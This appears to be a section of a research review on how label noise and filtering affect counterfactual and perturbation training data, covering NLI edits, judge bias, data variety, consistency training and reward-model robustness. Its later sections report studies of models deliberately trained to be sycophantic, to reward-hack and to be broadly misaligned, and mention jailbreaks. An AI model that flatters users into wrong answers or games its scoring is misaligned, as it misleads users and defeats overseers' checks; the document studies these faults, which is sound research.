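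*WANLI* could favour ambiguous pairs because people labelled all of them afterwards. Without that labelling, the same rule would collect label errors. Chen and colleagues looked for ambiguity earlier, when they chose which examples to edit.

Adding the *DISCO* edits to *WANLI* raised a student model's average from 65.9 to 75.1 on the robustness tests and from 78.0 to 80.1 on the out-of-distribution sets, although the training set also grew by 75,000 examples. The edits that passed the *DISCO* filter were less repetitive than hand-written ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a set overlap. *DISCO* does not report the score before filtering, so the filter may still have removed a lot of variety.

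### Why difficult examples look like errors

The earlier arithmetic about adversarial attacks also applies to ordinary training data. In a two-label task with 5% wrong labels, about 32% of the examples that a 90%-accurate model appears to get wrong are mislabelled.

For a noise rate r and a model with accuracy a, the share of errors among the flagged examples is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)).

The table applies this to 10,000 edits, 500 of which have wrong labels. It assumes the model is equally accurate on edits with right and wrong labels.

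| Model's accuracy | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Errors among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

Deleting every edit that the 90% model flags removes nine tenths of the errors and only a tenth of the good edits, but that tenth contains every correct edit that the model gets wrong. If the model is the student, or relies on the same shortcuts, the deleted edits include the examples that would have corrected the student, such as positive reviews of horror films. This is a good reason to use a judge that is stronger than the student. A team without one could have people read only the 1,400 flagged edits and find up to 450 of the 500 errors, for about a seventh of the work of reading every edit.

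Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, found the same overlap between difficulty and error in maths problems written by a model. They measured difficulty by how often a student model failed to reach the intended answer in 16 attempts. Among the problems the student model could solve, harder ones were more likely to contain faulty reasoning, yet training on harder problems gave better results. In the Nvidia study of programming solutions, the gain from harder problems also seemed to outweigh the harm from errors. The student models in both studies learned from worked solutions, so the errors may have harmed them less than wrong labels would.

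### Edits that change too few features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* is the most detailed work on what counterfactuals fail to cover. Joshi and He start with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a simple classifier trained on them learns to rely only on verbs. It then fails when another editor changes "two children" to "three children".

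They make this precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed strength, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Consider film reviews with two reliable features, the overall verdict (strength 0.5) and the detailed opinions (0.87), and one spurious feature, the genre (1). Least squares then gives these weights:

| Feature | Originals only | Edits change both reliable features | Edits change only the verdict |
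|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Detailed opinions | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Genre | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Error on new data | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ideal model's, on data where genre is unrelated to the label. Training on complete edits recovers the ideal model. When editors change only the verdict, the student loses its shortcut but also its best evidence, and its error is higher than if it had been trained without edits.

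Incomplete edits cause this kind of harm only if the features they change are weak enough. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77% of the reliable features' combined squared strength, though solving the model under their stated assumptions gives 50%. In the example, the verdict accounts for 25%, which is below both thresholds.

To test the idea on real text, they sorted the SNLI edits that Kaushik and colleagues wrote by hand by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. The baseline was trained on the same total number of ordinary SNLI examples.

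| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

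Training on replaced words improved accuracy on replaced words and lowered it on all five other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacement lowered accuracy on other types less, probably because it is a broad category that overlaps with them.

The results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. There, training on replaced words raised accuracy on all the other types of edit by about 2 to 12 points. But the edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the student could still learn other features from thousands of originals. This suggests mixing edits with plenty of ordinary data as a precaution.

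Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose when the researchers added more types of edit while holding the total at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits of the usual kinds did not help as much. Counterfactuals beat an equal number of ordinary examples only in sets of fewer than about 2,000, and the advantage depended on the model being trained. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with counterfactuals and 59.7% without, while the better-trained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

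Some edits made a shortcut stronger. Workers often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not", so negation predicted contradiction even better than in the original examples. On two tests where negation is misleading, training on the edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%. A label check would keep these edits, because they could all be correctly labelled. *DISCO* addresses this problem by discarding edits that use common negation words to flip the label, even when the new label is correct.

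A label filter can also remove most of the edits of one type. Suppose a generator writes 200 edits of each of five types, and the judge rejects 10% of four types but 80% of the edits that change a number. The filter keeps 76% of the edits overall, which looks harmless, but the share that change a number falls from 20% to about 5%. A team should check the retention rate for each type of edit and generate more of any type that the filter has nearly removed.

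### Originals that lose their counterfactuals

Even when the judge rejects edits at random, deleting a counterfactual but keeping its original also leaves nothing to cancel the shortcut in that original. The counterfactual would have cancelled it by keeping the original's spurious feature and reversing the label.

Suppose the genre matches the label in 80% of 1,000 original reviews. It then matches the label in 20% of their counterfactuals, and so in half of the full set.

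| What the team keeps | Examples | Genre agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,000 | 80% |
| All originals and all counterfactuals | 2,000 | 50% |
| All originals, 60% of counterfactuals at random | 1,600 | 57.5% |
| All originals, 60% of counterfactuals chosen by a biased judge | 1,600 | 62.5% |
| Complete pairs only | 1,200 | 50% |

The biased judge itself relies on genre. It rejects 400 of the 800 counterfactuals whose new label goes against their genre, and none of the other 200. It keeps the same share of examples as random rejection, but leaves more of the shortcut in the data.

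Removing the original along with its rejected counterfactual restores the balance, because genre agrees with the label exactly once in every complete pair. But this also discards 400 correctly labelled originals. It is usually better to generate another edit of the same review, and to drop the original only if several attempts fail.

There is some evidence that the balance between original and counterfactual examples matters. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech, replacing different shares of the training data with hand-written counterfactuals while keeping the total size fixed. As the share of counterfactuals rose, in-distribution performance fell steadily, while out-of-distribution performance was best when originals and counterfactuals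 were about equal in number and then declined. The researchers suggest that the classifiers began to learn cues specific to the edits. Another possible explanation is that too many counterfactuals reverse the original correlation. If 80% of the reviews are counterfactuals, genre agrees with the label in only 32% of them, so "horror" becomes a sign of a positive review.

When counterfactuals made up half of the training data, BERT's out-of-distribution F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on sentiment and from 0.63 to 0.66 on hate speech. On sexism it rose from 0.56 to 0.66, although only a quarter of the training data were counterfactuals and all of them changed sexist text to non-sexist text. Edits can therefore help without perfect pairing. Sen and colleagues also found that a mixture of edit types worked best for hate speech, as Joshi and He would predict, but that using only edits that changed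 gendered words worked better for sexism.

### What a biased judge does over repeated rounds

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* describes mathematically how a judge's preferences are passed to a student. The student estimates the coefficients of a linear model from a small set of real data, generates new data from its estimate, and retrains on the points the judge accepts. The judge has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if the outcome is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

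With the noise variance set to 1, the student's squared error in each coefficient starts at 1/m, where m measures how much real data bears on that coefficient. After one round it is roughly

v/n + b² + v²/m.

Here n is the number of accepted synthetic examples and b reflects the judge's bias. The factor v is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when filtering reduces random variation more. The theorem also has a small term that disappears if the judge is unbiased. Filtering helps if it reduces the random error by more than the bias adds.

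With v = 0.6, b = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067 when m = 100, but rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0035 when m = 1,000. The same judge improves a student trained on little real data and harms one trained on more, so a filter that worked in a small pilot may increase the error in a larger project.

Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance between the student's estimate and the judge's by some factor below 1. If the factor is 0.8, only 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. As long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the student ends up with the judge's estimate, including its bias. A stricter judge speeds this up but does not change the final estimate. With a slightly biased judge, accuracy can therefore improve for several rounds and then stall or decline.

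The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The images improved quickly and then levelled off with a strong judge, but levelled off early or got worse with weak judges. The best result scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits.

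The researchers attribute part of the gap to the judge rejecting the kinds of image that were harder to generate. They had expected some of this, so they kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately to stop the easy digits from crowding out the rest. But even with a quota for each digit, the filter can still remove unusual ways of writing that digit. Quotas for each label or type of edit in perturbation data have the same limit, though they are easy to add and better than a single threshold.

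If a team generates and filters edits once, only the first-round trade-off applies. The long-run result matters when each student generates the edits for the next round and the same judge filters them every time.

### Variety in synthetic data

If filters can reduce variety, it matters how much variety helps a model. *SPARQ* comes closest to testing this directly, because it compares ways of selecting data at a fixed size and measures accuracy in and out of distribution. Havrilla and colleagues started from 7,500 competition problems and had a model write hundreds of thousands of new ones. They measured variety by the number of different mathematical skills the problems required.

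Selecting harder problems improved in-distribution accuracy. Selecting more varied problems did no better than random selection on in-distribution tests, but gave better results on a harder, unfamiliar competition, especially when the student model could make many attempts at each problem. Testing only in distribution would have missed this benefit.

Trying to generate varied problems was less successful. The method that aimed most for variety produced training data with about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method, but its student scored 44% on the in-distribution test, while the simplest method's student scored 47%. That student also did better out of distribution. The likely reason is that the more elaborate method kept basing new problems on the hardest existing ones. Some of those were faulty and their faults carried over to the new problems, so varied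 data still needs to be checked.

Other recent studies disagree about the value of variety:

- *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes sets of school maths problems generated from between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems. More varied sets tended to produce better students.
- *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) reports that balancing topics did not improve on choosing by difficulty. On one collection, choosing by difficulty scored 46.4, two methods based on variety each scored 45.3, and difficulty combined with one of them scored 44.4.
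- *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a filter against near-duplicates that was so strict that it left only 197 training examples in one subject. Loosening it gave a better classifier, but mainly because the training set grew.

Using several generators is another way to add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers from one model or four. The models trained on four sources predicted human-written text better, and their output was more varied.

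The effects on safety were mixed. The researchers counted dangerous, well-written answers to harmful requests. With several source models, the 70-billion-parameter student gave such answers more often as the sources got larger, but with a single source, it gave them less often when that source went from small to medium. Schaffelder and Gatt point out that their sources also differed in style and safety training, so variety may not be the cause.

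None of these studies varied how strictly labels were checked on perturbation data while keeping the size of the training set fixed. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) has a more typical test of a filter. It reports that filtering generated questions about images raised scores from 72.2 to 73.0 on one data set and from 58.8 to 63.3 on another. Both test sets resembled the training data, so the scores could not show whether the filter had also removed examples that would have helped on different data.

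## Label quality in training against sycophancy, reward hacking and biased grading

Developers also use perturbation pairs to change how a model behaves. They often target sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The perturbation adds a misleading cue to a prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and the correct response stays the same. The label is a whole response instead of a category, and the model being trained often writes it.

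### A model's own answers as labels

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a prompt that has no misleading cue. Developers then add such a cue and fine-tune the model to give the same answer.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an example. In the clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the second prompt, the user suggests 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14. If the model answers 7 to the clean prompt, it learns to answer 7 to the second prompt too. But if it makes the user's mistake and answers 14, it learns to tell the user that 14 is right, which is the behaviour that the training should remove.

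The rate of label noise in BCT is the model's error rate on clean prompts. The errors are probably systematic, since a model tends to fail on the same kinds of question. They do the most harm when the user's cue suggests a tempting mistake, because the model is then likely to make the same mistake on the clean prompt.

The advantage of consistency training is that nobody has to supply correct answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that training against one bias also reduced eight others. But the method needs a prompt that doesn't trigger the bias, which isn't always possible. If a model favours the first option in a list, for example, no such prompt exists, because every list has a first option.

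Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity on the prompt with the cue to match its activity on the clean prompt. This removes the written label, but if the model misunderstands the clean prompt, the target will still be bad. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), BCT protected better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. ACT had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

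### Training faulty models to be consistent

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model that writes the labels already has a fault. They used 108 models that they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults:

- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms users' wrong answers to divisor problems.
- **Reward hacking:** it exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.
- **Emergent misalignment:** it behaves badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
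- **Spurious correlation:** it treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a positive verdict.

The sycophantic models learned from about 20 examples in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. The models also learned to confirm wrong answers, which a label check would not have caught because every label was correct.

Each faulty model then answered new prompts and trained on the results, using one of seven methods. Two were BCT and ACT, and the other five generate answers and then select, check, score or revise them. For example, one keeps the answer in which the model is most confident, and another prompts the model to improve its own draft.

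| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault declined | Mean change with BCT (points) | Mean change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Emergent misalignment and reward hacking generally declined, sycophancy rose, and spurious correlations showed no overall trend. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency removes unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

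The earlier results for BCT and ACT came from ordinary models, so the rise in sycophancy doesn't contradict them. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were often sycophantic in their clean answers too, and training copied this. The starting model also mattered. The five methods other than BCT and ACT raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but left it almost unchanged in the version already trained to follow instructions.

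The large falls in reward hacking may be partly misleading. According to one of the study's tables, models trained with BCT and ACT scored 25.7% and 28.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. If those figures are right, some models may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their general ability, but averages elsewhere in the study are inconsistent with them. Model size may also matter, since reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average.

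### When selection makes a fault worse

Several of the methods generate a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition for when this amplifies a fault. Let

η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault.

If η never falls as s rises, the selected answers show the fault at least as often as ordinary ones, and generating more candidates never lowers that rate. If η never rises as s rises, selection has the opposite effect.

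Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 50% of the time. Selecting the highest-scoring of three candidates gives a high-scoring answer 7/8 of the time, so the selected answer has the fault with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 57.5%. This probability approaches 60% as the number of candidates grows.

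In the experiments, η was mostly close to flat, varying by less than ten points between the lowest and highest scores. Selection should therefore make little difference, which was often the case. When models scored their own answers, training on a single candidate reduced reward hacking by 22.0%, while choosing among eight had no effect.

Africa and Mani conclude that a shift in the whole distribution of labels explains more than selection does. The labels can differ in content and style from the faulty model's usual answers, even when there is only one candidate. In a control experiment, they trained models on their single most probable answer to each prompt, without scoring. Reward hacking still declined in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%.

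Selection may matter more for sycophancy. On average, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control, while four of the five methods that select, check, score or revise answers raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Only one of those methods differed significantly from the control in a paired test, and most also sampled their answers differently. But selecting answers with a separate reward model gave a similar result, with sycophancy falling in only 2 of 20 runs.

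### Labels from a weaker or stronger model

The same study tested whether it matters which model writes the labels. The researchers replaced some of the labels for reward-hacking versions of Llama-3.1-8B with answers from another model. The table shows the change in reward hacking, averaged over five methods.

| Source of the new labels | None replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
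| 8B model | −19.5% | −27.8% | −39.0% |
| 70B model | −24.9% | −11.7% | −2.4% |

Labels from the weaker model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while labels from the stronger model nearly eliminated that reduction. The test changed which model produced the labels but didn't measure how many of each model's labels were wrong, so the result doesn't show that noisier labels are better.

Africa and Mani offer three explanations: the 8B labels may be more varied, the 70B labels may be too unlike the student's own answers, or a labeller of similar size may suit the student's internal representations better. They did not test any of these.

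The study's two results with no labels replaced should match, but they differ by more than five points. The study gives the starting rate of reward hacking as 22.8%, so the rate cannot have fallen by 39 percentage points. If the reported changes are relative, it fell to about 14%. The main text describes the 8B labeller as instruction-tuned, but the appendix calls it a base model.

The test is still a reason not to assume that a stronger model writes better training responses. It provides little evidence about using a stronger model as a filter, because the 70B model replaced labels instead of accepting or rejecting them.

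### Reward models trained on edited answers

Developers train other models to earn high scores from a reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers or bullet points, those models learn to produce them whether or not they help. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, so an edit can create label noise by changing which answer is better.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 28 kinds of edit that should not change the ranking of two answers. Swapping the format of the final answers to maths problems lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

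To make a reward model more robust, they had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the answers in its training data. One version of the model treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the original's score. Another, the "regularised" version, was penalised for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

(R(answer) − s)² + α(R(answer) − R(paraphrase))²,

where R is the model's score, s is the recorded score, and α was usually 10. Both versions assume that the paraphrase is as good as the original. Suppose a prompt asks for two ocean animals and the answer is "Dolphin and shark". A paraphrase that adds a whale no longer follows the instruction, but the model still learns to score it like the original.

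Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the original test pairs, then on the edited ones.

| Test | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

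Paraphrases improved accuracy on edited pairs in three of the four categories but lowered it somewhat on the originals. On safety, accuracy fell on both sets, and the gap narrowed only because the drop was larger on the originals. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of the paraphrases by hand and did not compare filtered with unfiltered ones, so the effect of faulty paraphrases is unknown.

### Crome and its unusual filter

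Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe Crome, a system that deliberately changes the quality of answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness. It then improves a rejected answer, or worsens a chosen one, in one quality at a time. If an answer names greenhouse gases as a cause of global warming without explaining why, an improved version might add that they trap heat. Crome labels the improved version as better, which is wrong if the added explanation is false.

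Crome also needs pairs that should tie. It makes most of these by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question that neither one answers. The answers aren't rewritten, so the label is nearly always right. The team also tried rewriting a worse answer to match the content of a better one, but acknowledges that the match was imperfect. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but the rewritten answers did best on *reWordBench* despite their less reliable labels.

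Crome's filter works in nearly the opposite way to the one in *DISCO*. It uses a reward model trained only on the original data and drops a pair if that model gives the labelled winner a probability of at least 0.8. It keeps a tie only if the model's probability is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The filter concentrates training on pairs that are difficult for the model, but it also favours mislabelled pairs.

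Crome generated about 11 edited pairs for every original and kept about 2.5, or 23%. Filtering can raise label noise if it keeps wrongly labeled pairs more often than correct ones. For example, 5% of 10,000 pairs might have wrong labels, and the filter might keep 20% of the correct pairs and 80% of the wrong ones. That would leave 1,900 correct pairs and 400 wrong ones, raising label noise from 5% to 17%. Crome also includes quality checks, such as automatic scoring for fluency, but a fluent answer can still have the wrong label.

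Even so, the reward models became much more robust. The table shows the accuracy of models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions.

| Training data | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | *reWordBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Crome, edits by Gemma-3-27B | Not reported | 85.2% | 67.9% |

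Crome raised accuracy on *reWordBench* by almost 13 points and slightly lowered it on ordinary test pairs. About three fifths of that gain remained when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, made the edits. Srivastava and colleagues did not measure the label noise from either editor or report results for a model trained on unfiltered pairs. The gain can therefore be attributed only to the method as a whole, and it is unclear whether the filter helped or hurt.

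### Later methods

Some newer methods use edits without adding them as labelled examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses simple rules to remove surface features, such as formatting, from the better answer in each pair, then measures how much its lead over the other answer changes. If the lead shrinks by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, the original pair's training weight also falls by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. A reversed lead lowers the weight further, but never below 0.1.

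Automatic checks reject edits that differ too much from the original or, in maths and code, change elements such as numbers. A bad edit that passes these checks can't add a wrong label, but it can give a good pair too little weight. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%.

Overall accuracy rose from 69.0% without weights to 73.1% when the system updated them throughout training, but fell to 66.4% when it fixed them before training began. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights are meant to counter. Liu and colleagues did not test the method without its checks on the edits.

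*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also uses rewritten answers indirectly, to help train a separate model that reconstructs the prompt from an answer. The reward model then uses a measure of how well the answer fits the prompt. This raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

Other methods target particular biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues for this approach because general counterfactuals can lack variety. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o adds a known bias to the rejected answer in a pair. A second GPT-4o call keeps the pair only if the rewritten answer alone shows the bias and the chosen answer is still better. Between 528 and 811 pairs remained for each of three reward models.

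This design limits the damage from failed edits. If GPT-4o fails to add the bias, the original label is usually still right, and the pair is just less useful. The label becomes wrong only if the rewrite makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one. But GPT-4o both edits and judges, so it may miss its own mistakes.

### Bias in the grader

A reward model can also learn a bias from the model that labels its training pairs. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between responses using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for different behaviours. The fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, so the labels still favoured sycophancy despite the instruction.

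The perturbation used to measure the effect keeps the content to be graded the same but has the user say they like or dislike it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings. A version of the reward model that could not give a positive weight to any behaviour listed as undesirable had similar results. Both changes correct the reward model directly, without relabelling any pairs, but someone must first have identified the bias.
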